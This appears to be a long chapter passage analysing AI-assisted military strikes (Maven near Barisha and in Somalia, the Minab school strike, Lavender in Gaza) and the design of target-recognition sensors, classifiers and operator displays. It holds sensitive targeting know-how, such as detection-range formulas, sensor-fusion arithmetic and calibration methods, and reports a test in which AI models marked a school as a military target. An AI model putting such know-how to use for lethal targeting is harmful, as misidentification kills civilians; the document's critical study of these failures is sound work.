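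None of these experiments varied both what trained operators expected and the labels a realistic recogniser gave them. Researchers could do this by adding a recogniser to Taylor's police simulation, in which a dispatcher's false report of a gun greatly increased the number of officers who fired. The dispatcher would tell some officers that the man had a gun and others that he had a phone, and in each group the software's label would sometimes match the report and sometimes contradict it. The software would need to be right most of the time, as a fielded system should be. The advisers in the drone and aircraft tasks were right only about half the time, so those experiments can't show how often operators would catch one error among a hundred correct labels.

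## What have AI-assisted strikes shown?

Armed forces have killed civilians in AI-assisted strikes, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the software made a mistake. In February 2026, a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. The original error seems to have been an outdated database entry, which neither the software nor its users corrected.

Most of the software in these cases is a decision support system, which proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. Little of the evidence about it comes from official statements by governments or armed forces. Unnamed insiders leaked much of it to journalists, and outsiders have inferred other facts from dates, satellite images and casualty counts.

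### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that, about 300 metres away, helicopters attacked a vehicle carrying a farm labourer called Barakat, who was on his way home with two friends. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

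Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. According to the book, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi treats the vehicle as Barakat's, but neither the book's account nor this identification is official. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, which it opened after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR.

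If the account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. Nothing published suggests that it also determined whether the men inside were fighters. The commander had to decide that during a raid, when any vehicle nearby might have been bringing reinforcements, so the more serious error would have been human.

The detection may still have mattered, since the vehicle might otherwise have passed unnoticed. A more sensitive detector finds more civilian vehicles as well as military ones, and someone has to tell them apart. It would also help to know what the commander saw on his screen. He would have learned little about the occupants from a plain "vehicle" label, but a label that suggested a threat could have influenced his decision.

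### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia in November 2026. They compared the two years before Maven's arrival there, which Manson dates to December 2017, with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which the deaths per strike follow:

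| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher death rate per strike.

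Maven was intended partly to find more targets faster, so it could have increased the number of wrong targets hit without making any single strike less accurate. If software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 2% to 1%, but an army then carried out 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of wrong targets hit would rise from two to three.

The higher share of later strikes that harmed civilians is only weak evidence that the risk rose. Based on the rounded figures, about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur by chance roughly one time in four.

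The rules for strikes had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the new rules let them attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whether or not that person threatened the United States. They also required less vetting by other government agencies. Bot Mutiny adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military increasingly used private contractors.

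The looser rules applied for about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. A better test would compare those eight months with the months after December 2017. If civilian harm had already risen by the summer, the rules would be the more likely cause. A rise that began only in December would be more consistent with Maven being the cause, although it wouldn't rule out the other changes.

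The result also depends on whose death count is used. Airwars infers its minimum figures from reports of each strike. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of February 2020, the US military's Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Its internal documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded by American and allied attacks in the first half of 2019. Using the official count, the comparison would be between zero deaths and two.

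Shabibi, who wrote the analysis, argues that there is no evidence for the claim by Maven's supporters that it reduced harm. The figures support this conclusion. He doesn't go further and claim that Maven caused the increase. As described earlier, more than half of Maven's first detections in Somalia were wrong, but nobody has published how many of them led to a strike. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, speaking of the system in general, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. Google was still Maven's technology partner when the software reached Somalia.

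### The school in Minab

On the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Pentagon hasn't released its inquiry, so what outsiders know about the decision comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times. The New Indian Express relays the Bloomberg account, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays the one in the Los Angeles Times. Together with satellite images, they allow a partial reconstruction:

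| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall separates the school building from a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Inferred by Amnesty International from satellite images, in Military Times |
| 2019 | An analyst notices changes at the site and records them in a tool with no link to the target database | Leaked |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon cuts Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one | Reported by Politico, in Military Times |
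| Days before the war | Negotiations collapse, and staff have to assess and approve over 1,000 potential targets within days | Leaked |
| 28 February 2026 | The missile hits the school while American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Press investigations; the US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility |

The satellite images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, but the target database still listed the building as part of a military site.

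The Decoder gives some of the reasons. The military's main database of this kind, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases are not connected to it. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, and the New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old.

The proposed target then went through intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders. Officials who knew the inquiry's findings said confidence that the site was military remained high throughout. But agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are right if they all rely on the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers would catch half of all wrong labels. About 3% of wrong labels would get past all five if they worked independently, compared with half if they all looked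 up the same database entry.

Commanders could also have asked for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether they did. According to the leaked findings, no one on the reduced civilian-harm team reviewed the site.

### Old data or too much reliance on AI?

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the people who compiled the target lists. His sources, who included former military officials, said the compound would have been on a list the United States had built over decades. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites that analysts have already classified. These sources knew the targeting process or aspects of the campaign, but he doesn't say they had seen the inquiry's findings.

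Citing officials familiar with those findings, Bloomberg later also blamed old intelligence and images, but it added excessive reliance on AI as a cause. Some personnel had expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind a target. Palantir disputes that its software was at fault, and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

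These accounts can all be true. The school could have been on the list because of an old entry and stayed there because users relied on Maven for a check it wasn't designed to perform. This would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias. Bloomberg reported that Palantir later developed functions for Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that such functions were needed but doesn't prove that their absence caused the strike.

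Maven's contribution remains unclear. The Washington Post reported that it generated and prioritised targets in the campaign. If Albergotti's sources are right about the old list, Maven more likely ranked an existing entry than proposed the school, but this is an inference. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said on the record that AI helped staff process large amounts of data and that people made the final decisions. He was describing the campaign in general, not the decision about Minab.

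The Minab strike looks like a failure of reference data and review, since the database entry for the school was wrong. No public evidence shows that a classifier misidentified the school as a barracks in a current image. A more accurate image classifier would have helped only if somebody had run it on recent images and reconsidered the entry when the result contradicted it.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, later tested part of this claim. It gave current models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, including one showing a playground with children, and asked them to mark or rank military targets. According to the Albanian news report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët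 ndihmës dhe civilët*, published by Albeu, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of the standard tests. Results varied considerably between manufacturers.

The Bulgarian article *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели* reports Anthropic's reply that the test measured image recognition, not Claude's part in any real operation. The request to find military targets may also have encouraged the models to choose one, and there was a real military compound next door. The published accounts don't compare the models with human analysts. Even so, the result is evidence that recent images alone would not have guaranteed the right answer. The test didn't cover Albergotti's other suggestion, an internet search.

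### Death tolls and official findings

Reported death tolls for Minab differ. The city's general prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In March, Military Times had reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. The prosecutor's later, more detailed count is lower than the March figure, but no independent body has published a list that would settle the difference.

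The Pentagon's inquiry began in March 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By October officials were describing the main inquiry as nearly complete. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said on the record only that the investigation was continuing. There was still no sign of a release in early December.

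According to Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, an Iranian report, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had attacked the school, and considered the attack a war crime. As reported, the mission's findings do not establish what Maven did.

### Lavender

Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza, assessed people instead of buildings or vehicles. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the magazines +972 and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. All the information they gave about its accuracy and use was leaked.

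According to the officers, the developers gave Lavender data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned what these people had in common, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often, and scored almost everybody in Gaza from 1 to 100. At its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. A classifier trained on such labels would tend to mark other civilian employees.

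About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then approved the list for wide use. If the same 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were not militants. In a population of about 2.2 million, that would be a false-alarm rate of less than 0.2%, so even a classifier that wrongly marks a very small share of civilians can put thousands of them on a list.

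The 10% figure has other weaknesses. The staff who checked the sample had to rely on the army's own intelligence, which may have contained some of the same mistakes as the training data. The officers also said that the score at which someone counted as a militant changed over time. People added under a lower threshold would probably have been misidentified more often than those in the original sample. And the figure doesn't show how many people on the list the army attacked.

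One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check can catch only women wrongly marked as targets. If 100 of 1,000 targets were wrong and 10 of those were women, removing the women would leave 90 wrong targets among 990, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to about 9%.

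The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The Guardian reported that a colonel in Israel's signals-intelligence unit had given a somewhat different account at a conference in Tel Aviv in February 2023. He explained how the unit used machine learning to find other Hamas members from known ones. His talk makes the officers' description of the technology more credible, but it doesn't confirm Lavender's error rate or the 20-second reviews.

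An army can have a rule that requires independent examination and still have an officer who spent 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military hasn't published records of how long each review took or how often reviewers rejected a name, which could show how widely staff followed the rule.

### Why strikes rarely isolate a classifier's error

To attribute a wrongful strike to a classifier, an investigator would need the classifier's original output, the data it received, reliable evidence of what was really there, and knowledge of what people would have decided without it. This information is not all public for any strike described here.

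Secrecy is one obstacle to assessing AI-assisted strikes. The United States still classifies the number of its strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven supported, and the public learned of Maven's reported role near Barisha only after seven years. Governments have a legitimate reason to hide details that would help an enemy deceive their software, but this secrecy also hides mistakes.

Armed forces may sometimes not know whether AI was used in a strike. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Hehir campaigns for legal limits on autonomous weapons, but the reported answer is plausible. If a log stores only the approved target, nobody can later tell whether the software proposed the target, moved it up a list or only displayed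 it on a map.

AI-assisted strikes also often lack a good comparison group. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The few strikes without it would be a poor comparison if they involved unusual targets or emergencies. Earlier wars are a poor comparison too, because the rules, weapons and enemies were different.

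The small number of strikes also makes comparison difficult. If the true share of strikes that harm civilians rose from 14% to 20%, researchers would need about 600 strikes in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise, but Airwars had 64 in one group and 153 in the other.

Journalists and investigators choose cases because civilians died, so these cases, like the accident investigations described earlier, can't provide an error rate. Such cases leave out, for example, correct labels that nobody questioned and any strikes that a commander called off because software had detected a child.

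## How should sensors and recognition software be designed?

Designers can make a recogniser less likely to mistake an airliner for a fighter, but it will then usually miss more fighters, give the operator more work or take longer to answer. For example, if the software reports a target only when two sensors both detect one, false alarms can fall from 10% to 1%, but the share of targets detected also falls, from 90% to 81%. Researchers have tested many such measures on benchmark data or in simulators, but few of their tests counted mistaken attacks.

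### Enough detail on the target

Johnson's cycle counts give observers an even chance of success, which is far too low for a decision to fire. Sjaardema and colleagues give a later formula that covers other chances. N is the number of cycles the device resolves across the target, and N50 is the number that gives an even chance:

chance of success = (N/N50)^E ÷ [1 + (N/N50)^E], where E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N50)

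For the device described earlier, which resolves 2 cycles per milliradian, and a vehicle 2.3 metres high, the formula gives these results if the observer has unlimited time:

| Distance | Cycles across the vehicle | Chance of recognising it as a tank | Chance of identifying the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 11.5 | 99% | 91% |
| 700 m | 6.6 | 87% | 52% |
| 1,150 m | 4 | 50% | 19% |
| 2,000 m | 2.3 | 15% | 5% |

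A 90% chance of identification takes 1.75 times as many cycles as an even chance, according to a conference paper by Leachtenauer. In this example, that factor puts the limit for 90% identification at about 410 metres. One version of the formula in the same paper, with a fixed exponent, raises the factor to 3.56 and reduces the distance to about 200 metres. The formula is therefore good enough for a first design, but only trials with the actual camera can show the distance beyond which crews should stop relying on it.

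Clutter and camouflage change N50 itself. For detecting a target with an infrared camera, a model from 2005 that Sjaardema and colleagues describe uses

N50 = 0.75 × C × [(C/ΔT)² + 1]

C is 1 in low clutter and 2.7 in high clutter. ΔT, the target's contrast in degrees, combines its average difference from the background with the variation across its surface. Suppose a camouflage net reduces the contrast from 3 degrees to 1. In low clutter, the observer needs 1.5 cycles instead of 0.8 and has to be nearly twice as close. In high clutter, the number rises from 3.7 to 16.8, and the observer has to be more than four times as close.

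Extra detail helps only if it shows the part that distinguishes the target. In a 1970 study, observers had to make out the engine intakes and the position of the fuselage to identify an F-100 fighter. Processing the image afterwards doesn't replace missing detail. In a 2008 test, contrast-enhancing software did not significantly improve recognition, perhaps because the important features were still too small to see.

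A buyer also has to check which scale a manufacturer uses, because the Army has since adopted the Targeting Task Performance metric, which counts cycles differently. According to *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*, one Johnson cycle corresponds to 2.7 of the newer cycles for recognition and identification. A camera that provides 17 of the newer cycles across a tank therefore offers about the same detail as one that provides 6.4 Johnson cycles.

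Both scales describe human observers, and software may need more or less detail. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, Reith and Wandell (2019) compared a neural network with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the data. The network matched the ideal observer for some patterns but not for others. This suggests that designers should measure how much detail each classifier needs, although the study used simple test patterns and doesn't give a cycle count for vehicles.

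More detail reduces random errors and the influence of expectation. But with the same detector, a lens that doubles the cycles on the target shows only a quarter of the area.

### Sensors that fail for different reasons

A second sensor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two sensors raises a false alarm on 10% of non-targets, and the software reports a target only if both do. The chance that both are wrong depends on r, the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the sensors always fail together:

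both wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10%, independent errors give 1%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1% + 4.5%, or 5.5%. The same formula applies to detection if each sensor finds 90% of targets. The last column of the table applies the results to 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers:

| Rule for reporting a target | False alarms | Targets detected | Share of alarms that are right |
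|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| Both agree, independent errors | 1% | 81% | 45% |
| Both agree, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 85.5% | 14% |
| Either is enough, independent errors | 19% | 99% | 5% |
| Either is enough, correlation 0.5 | 14.5% | 94.5% | 6% |

A designer who assumed independence would expect nearly half of the alarms to be right, but if the true correlation were 0.5, only about one in seven would be.

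Two cameras side by side have strongly correlated errors because the same fog or wooden decoy affects both. An infrared camera and a radar measure different things, so a decoy maker has to imitate both the target's heat and its radar echo. But different sensors can still share errors through their training data or tracking software. If the developers collected both sets of training images at one site, both classifiers may have learned to rely on the same field in the background. If one tracker supplies both classifiers, it can give them both another aircraft's data as if it came from the target.

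The correlation between the sensors' errors also changes with conditions. Heavy rain can weaken the infrared image and some radar signals together, so errors that were nearly independent on a clear day may coincide in a storm. Measuring how often errors coincide takes a lot of data. If both sensors mistake the same non-target for a target 1% of the time, developers need about 1,000 recorded non-targets to see ten cases.

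A radar also reveals its own position when it transmits, and small drones can spare little weight or power for a second sensor. Designers can combine several detection methods within a single sensor. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey of 30 years of work, argues that it makes little sense to search for a single best method because different environments suit different methods.

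### What a silent transponder proves

Modern military systems encrypt both the query to a friend-or-foe transponder and its reply, so a correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, and how weak depends on what other aircraft are flying.

Suppose 60% of the aircraft in an area are civilian, 39% are friendly and 1% are hostile. Civilian aircraft can't answer the encrypted query, hostile ones don't, and one friendly transponder in twenty has failed. An aircraft that doesn't answer has about a 95% chance of being civilian, a 3% chance of being friendly and a 1.6% chance of being hostile. The lack of an answer rules out most friendly aircraft, but it doesn't help distinguish a hostile aircraft from an airliner. In an area without civilian traffic, where 99% of aircraft are friendly and 1% are hostile, the lack of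 an answer raises the probability that an aircraft is hostile from 1% to 17%.

When an aircraft doesn't answer an identification signal, the display should show "no reply" separately and leave the aircraft's identity unchanged. The equipment can also automatically reject replies that don't come from the aircraft's distance and direction, whereas on USS Vincennes someone had to move the selected distance by hand. A transponder that tests itself can warn the pilot that it has failed, which the Tornado's airmen didn't know in 2003. None of these changes solves the problem of aircraft that keep silent on purpose. Friendly pilots sometimes have a good reason to switch the transponder off, because an enemy can detect its radio replies.

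### Training on other backgrounds

Developers can keep software from using the ground as a cue by showing each vehicle on many kinds of ground, or by cutting vehicles out of their images and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Either way, every vehicle needs the same mix of backgrounds. If tanks appear on grass, sand and snow but lorries only on grass, snow still indicates a tank. Covering 40 vehicles in five kinds of scene takes 200 combinations. ATRNet-STAR, the large Chinese data set described earlier, shows most of its vehicles on only one kind of ground.

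Pasting vehicles onto new backgrounds is cheaper than collecting new images but less realistic, particularly for radar, where the vehicle's shadow and the echoes between it and the ground won't match. It also requires an outline of every vehicle. SlotSAR, Jang and colleagues' method that works without such outlines, separated vehicles from clutter almost as well when the depression angle changed as in the standard test (35.2% overlap versus 36.8%). This suggests that finding a vehicle may be less sensitive to the angle than identifying it, although the outlines SlotSAR produced were rough in both tests.

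Inspecting the trained model can reveal a shortcut before anyone has images from another site. Scharf and colleagues altered one background pixel in every MSTAR image so that its brightness indicated the class. A model trained on these images scored 99.3% on test images with the same alteration but 92.7% on unaltered ones. When they calculated how much each pixel contributed to the model, the altered pixel stood out. However, they already knew which pixel they had altered, and a real shortcut spread over a whole field would be harder to recognise.

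Training on varied backgrounds may also teach the classifier to ignore useful context, such as the lake around a boat. One solution is to have a separate part of the software estimate what an object is likely to be based on its location, so that people can see how much the location contributed to the answer.

### Calibrating the scores

Calibration matches a classifier's confidence to how often it is right. Developers test the classifier on labelled images it didn't train on, then group its answers by confidence. If 150 of the 200 answers with about 90% confidence are right, the scores in that group are about 15 points too high.

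A common correction is to divide all the raw scores by one number, called the temperature, before the softmax formula converts them into percentages. Developers choose the temperature that makes the confidence fit the new images best. Chuan Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this method often worked as well as more complicated ones. The recogniser in the earlier example gave raw scores of 5 for "launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "tank", which the formula converts into 94% confidence in "launcher". Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 gives 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 74%.

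Calibration changes the classifier's confidence but not the order of the classes, so the classifier still makes the same mistakes. A system that reports targets above 80% would no longer report this launcher, and its operators would have to choose a new threshold or accept more misses.

Calibration can't correct the software's confidence in objects unlike any in its training data. In the earlier example, the launcher and the unfamiliar object both scored 94%, so calibration lowers both scores to 74%.

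### How a classifier can answer "none of these"

Open-set rejection lets a classifier reject an object instead of assigning it to one of its known classes. The simplest method rejects every object for which the classifier's confidence is below a set threshold. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, points out that this method assumes unfamiliar objects get low scores. The example above shows that this assumption is unsafe.

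Other methods measure how far an object is from the training examples. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) applies one to the radio signals of drones:

1. The developers train a network on the known types of drone. The network turns each signal into a list of numbers, which serves as its position in a space where similar signals are close together.
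2. For each type, they calculate the average position and how widely the examples spread in each direction.
3. The software measures how far a new signal is from each average. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a given gap as larger in directions where the examples vary little.
4. Each type has its own limit, equal to the average distance of its examples plus three standard deviations.
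5. The software finds the nearest type. If the signal is within that type's limit, it gets the type's name. Otherwise the software labels it "unknown" and stores it, so that it can later group similar unknowns into possible new types.

The same steps would work for vehicles. Suppose the examples of tanks have an average distance of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the limit is 3.5. A new object is at a distance of 4 from the tanks and farther from everything else. The software labels it "unknown", even if "tank" has the highest softmax score.

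*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* describes the limit as a 99.7% confidence boundary, on the assumption that the distances follow a bell curve. This means the software should wrongly reject very few drones of known types, but it doesn't indicate how many unknown drones the software will reject. An unknown drone whose signal resembles that of a known type can be well inside the limit.

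*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) presents a method for rejecting unknown objects that a classifier would otherwise accept with high confidence. The method checks whether there is enough evidence for the class the classifier has chosen. It combines how well the object fits nearby examples of that class with how much of the object the known classes leave unexplained. On three sets of photographs, including one of aircraft, it substantially reduced the number of unknown objects that classifiers accepted with high confidence. Any method can catch more unknowns by rejecting more of everything, so the paper made the comparison fair by using settings that rejected the same share of known objects.

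For radar, *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) uses micro-Doppler, the small frequency changes that moving parts such as rotor blades add to an echo. The software learns a boundary around the known drones and groups the rejected ones by physical features. A rotor cue belongs to the drone itself, unlike the grass around a tank, although another drone may have similar blades. These tests used drones and photographs, so they provide little evidence about how often a recogniser would reject an unfamiliar armoured vehicle in a SAR or infrared image.

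*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) leaves the recognition system unchanged and estimates how reliable its decisions are. If trials on military data supported the method, an army could use it with a recogniser it had bought and couldn't retrain.

When a recogniser rejects an object as "unknown", someone has to check it. Suppose a recogniser processes 950 familiar and 50 unfamiliar objects, and rejects 5% of the familiar ones and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. It labels about 78 objects "unknown", of which only 30 are unfamiliar, and misidentifies the other 20 unfamiliar objects. If operators learn that most objects labelled "unknown" are ordinary lorries, they may start ignoring the label. An operator who expects an attack may also treat "unknown" as "hostile", which would be worse than having no such label.

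The rejection rate also serves as a warning. If software that usually rejects 5% of objects suddenly rejects 40%, the weather, the terrain or the sensor has probably changed. Before classifying anything, the software can also check whether its training data included the current sensor type and viewing angle. This check takes little computation, and it would have flagged the change of sensor and angle in the Air Force program described earlier.

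### Separating beliefs from evidence

A recogniser that reports a single probability mixes the sensor's measurements with assumptions made beforehand. It can keep the two separate by storing each piece of evidence with its time, source and likelihood ratio, and multiplying the ratios by the prior odds only at the end. This also lets an operator delete an entry that turns out to be wrong.

The display can then show how much the answer depends on the assumption. With the likelihood ratio of 18 from the first section's example, the probability that an alarm is a launcher rises from 15% to 95% as the assumed share of launchers rises from 1% to 50%. The software can also calculate the share needed to reach a given probability. For this alarm to be 90% likely to be a launcher, a commander would have to believe that at least one in three vehicles on that road is a launcher (prior odds of 1 to 2),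 which an intelligence officer can assess or dispute.

Displaying the prior may make operators even more reluctant to report a launcher, because they constantly see that launchers are rare. The volunteers who searched luggage likewise missed more tools when tools were rare. And if nobody knows the true share, a precise figure on a screen may look more reliable than it is, so displaying a range of priors is safer.

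Database entries are priors too, and they become outdated. If 2% of listed military buildings change their use each year, about 18% will have changed after ten years. Each entry should therefore show when it was last checked and when it expires, after which nobody may use it to approve a strike. Extending the expiry date should require new evidence, because a reviewer who only looks at the old record will usually confirm it. When an analyst records a change in another database, that should also suspend the entry, which reportedly didn't happen in the Minab case.

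Checking 20,000 entries once a year means checking about 80 every working day, so an army would probably have to shorten its list. Expiry dates should apply only to entries that mark sites as targets, such as barracks. If the record that protects a hospital also expired, the hospital would lose its protection.

The tracking software needs a similar safeguard for measurements that contradict its prediction. It can keep the readings it rejects and start a second track when several of them fit together. If clutter produces a stray reading in 10% of radar sweeps and the sweeps are independent, the chance of stray readings in three given consecutive sweeps is about 1 in 1,000. However, this approach adds false tracks to a crowded display, which can cause confusion about which number belongs to which aircraft.

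Designers can also require more evidence when a mistake would kill civilians. For a target with a prior probability of 10%, the rule given earlier for weighing a wrong attack against a miss leads to these requirements:

| Harm of a wrong attack compared with a miss | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 9 |
| 10 times as great | 91% | 90 |
| 50 times as great | 98% | 450 |

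A single sensor in the fusion example has a likelihood ratio of 9, which just meets the lowest requirement. Two sensors that agree have a combined ratio of 81 if their errors are independent, which is slightly too low for the second row. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined ratio is only about 16. Higher requirements mean more missed targets. Someone in command has to set a value for how much worse it is to kill a family than to let a launcher escape, and answer for it, because the value can't be calculated.

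### What the Navy built after Vincennes

TADMUS, the US Navy's research programme on decisions under stress, produced some of the few display designs that researchers have tested with experienced crews. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) names the USS Stark and USS Vincennes incidents as the programme's starting point. A display that only made crews more cautious about firing would have helped on Vincennes, but it would have made Stark's crew even less likely to fire on their attacker.

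Hutchins and her co-authors estimate that a crew with complete data would use about twelve variables to identify an aircraft and judge its intent, and that two or three are rarely enough. Crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. Flight 655 was at about 12,400 feet when the captain turned the firing key, so even the correct altitude would have been ambiguous by this standard. Its steady climb was more informative. Hutchins and her co-authors therefore recommend showing how values change over time.

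Experienced teams in the Navy's simulator made several mistakes that resemble those on Vincennes. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that teams mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attached past events to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first assessment regardless of new information. The Vincennes crew may have reported a descent because they misremembered or because they confused track numbers. These findings make both explanations more plausible but can't show which is right.

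The prototype display was meant to reduce this load on memory. One panel plotted each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. Another showed which actions the rules required and when. A third, called "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for a label, the evidence against it and the assumptions needed to accept it, such as that the aircraft carried a weapon. The crew could then look for ways to check an assumption, such as sending a friendly aircraft to investigate.

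In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain that the third panel also shows which information is missing. They cite a 1988 study in which Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias when displays made uncertainty about enemy positions explicit. They chose displays that describe the situation over ones that only give an instruction, because someone who sees "engage" has to work out the reasons afterwards. The designers also kept the raw data available because users had asked for access to it before a decision to fire.

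Eight expert teams tested an early version of the display. Each team went through four crowded, ambiguous scenarios, two with the display beside the existing system and two with the existing system alone. With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but the difference had disappeared by the end. They were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They needed fewer messages to exchange sensor data, and they rated the display's usefulness 6 out of 7.

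The results are encouraging but don't show that the display would prevent another Vincennes. Morrison and colleagues scored contacts identified, actions taken and messages sent, but not how many harmless aircraft teams fired on. The number of aircraft that teams warned or illuminated with radar didn't change. More timely defence against real threats would help a ship in Stark's position, but a display could produce that result just by making crews quicker to act, which could also endanger airliners.

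The trial also didn't test the panels separately. Commanders and their tactical officers mostly used the panels for quick decisions, whereas users thought the list of evidence helped most when they had time. The list, which was intended to counter confirmation bias, may therefore get the least attention in an emergency. Teams with the display asked slightly more often which aircraft an unclear order referred to, as the crew of Vincennes needed to ask about track 4474, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

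Lists of evidence can also mislead. The captain of the Vincennes later listed sixteen indications for firing and three against. Seeing that list on a screen might have made him more certain, even though several of the sixteen were weak. The software should therefore show the strength of each indication and group those that come from the same source. For example, "no answer to warnings" might multiply the odds that an aircraft is an attacker by 1.2, while a steady climb might divide them by 4.

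### Who judges first?

The interface can hide the software's judgement until the operator has recorded his own, so that the software can't influence his first judgement. Reviewers can also use the record later to tell whether he agreed with the software or gave in to it. This feature is easy to build, but the experiments described earlier suggest that it doesn't prevent automation bias. Holbrook's volunteers had all given a first answer, and they still reversed most of the answers that the robot contradicted.

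There is some evidence that deciding before seeing an AI's advice can help. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice about the ingredients of meals, including having them decide first. As a group, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants least liked the designs that helped them most, so military operators might switch such a feature off if they could.

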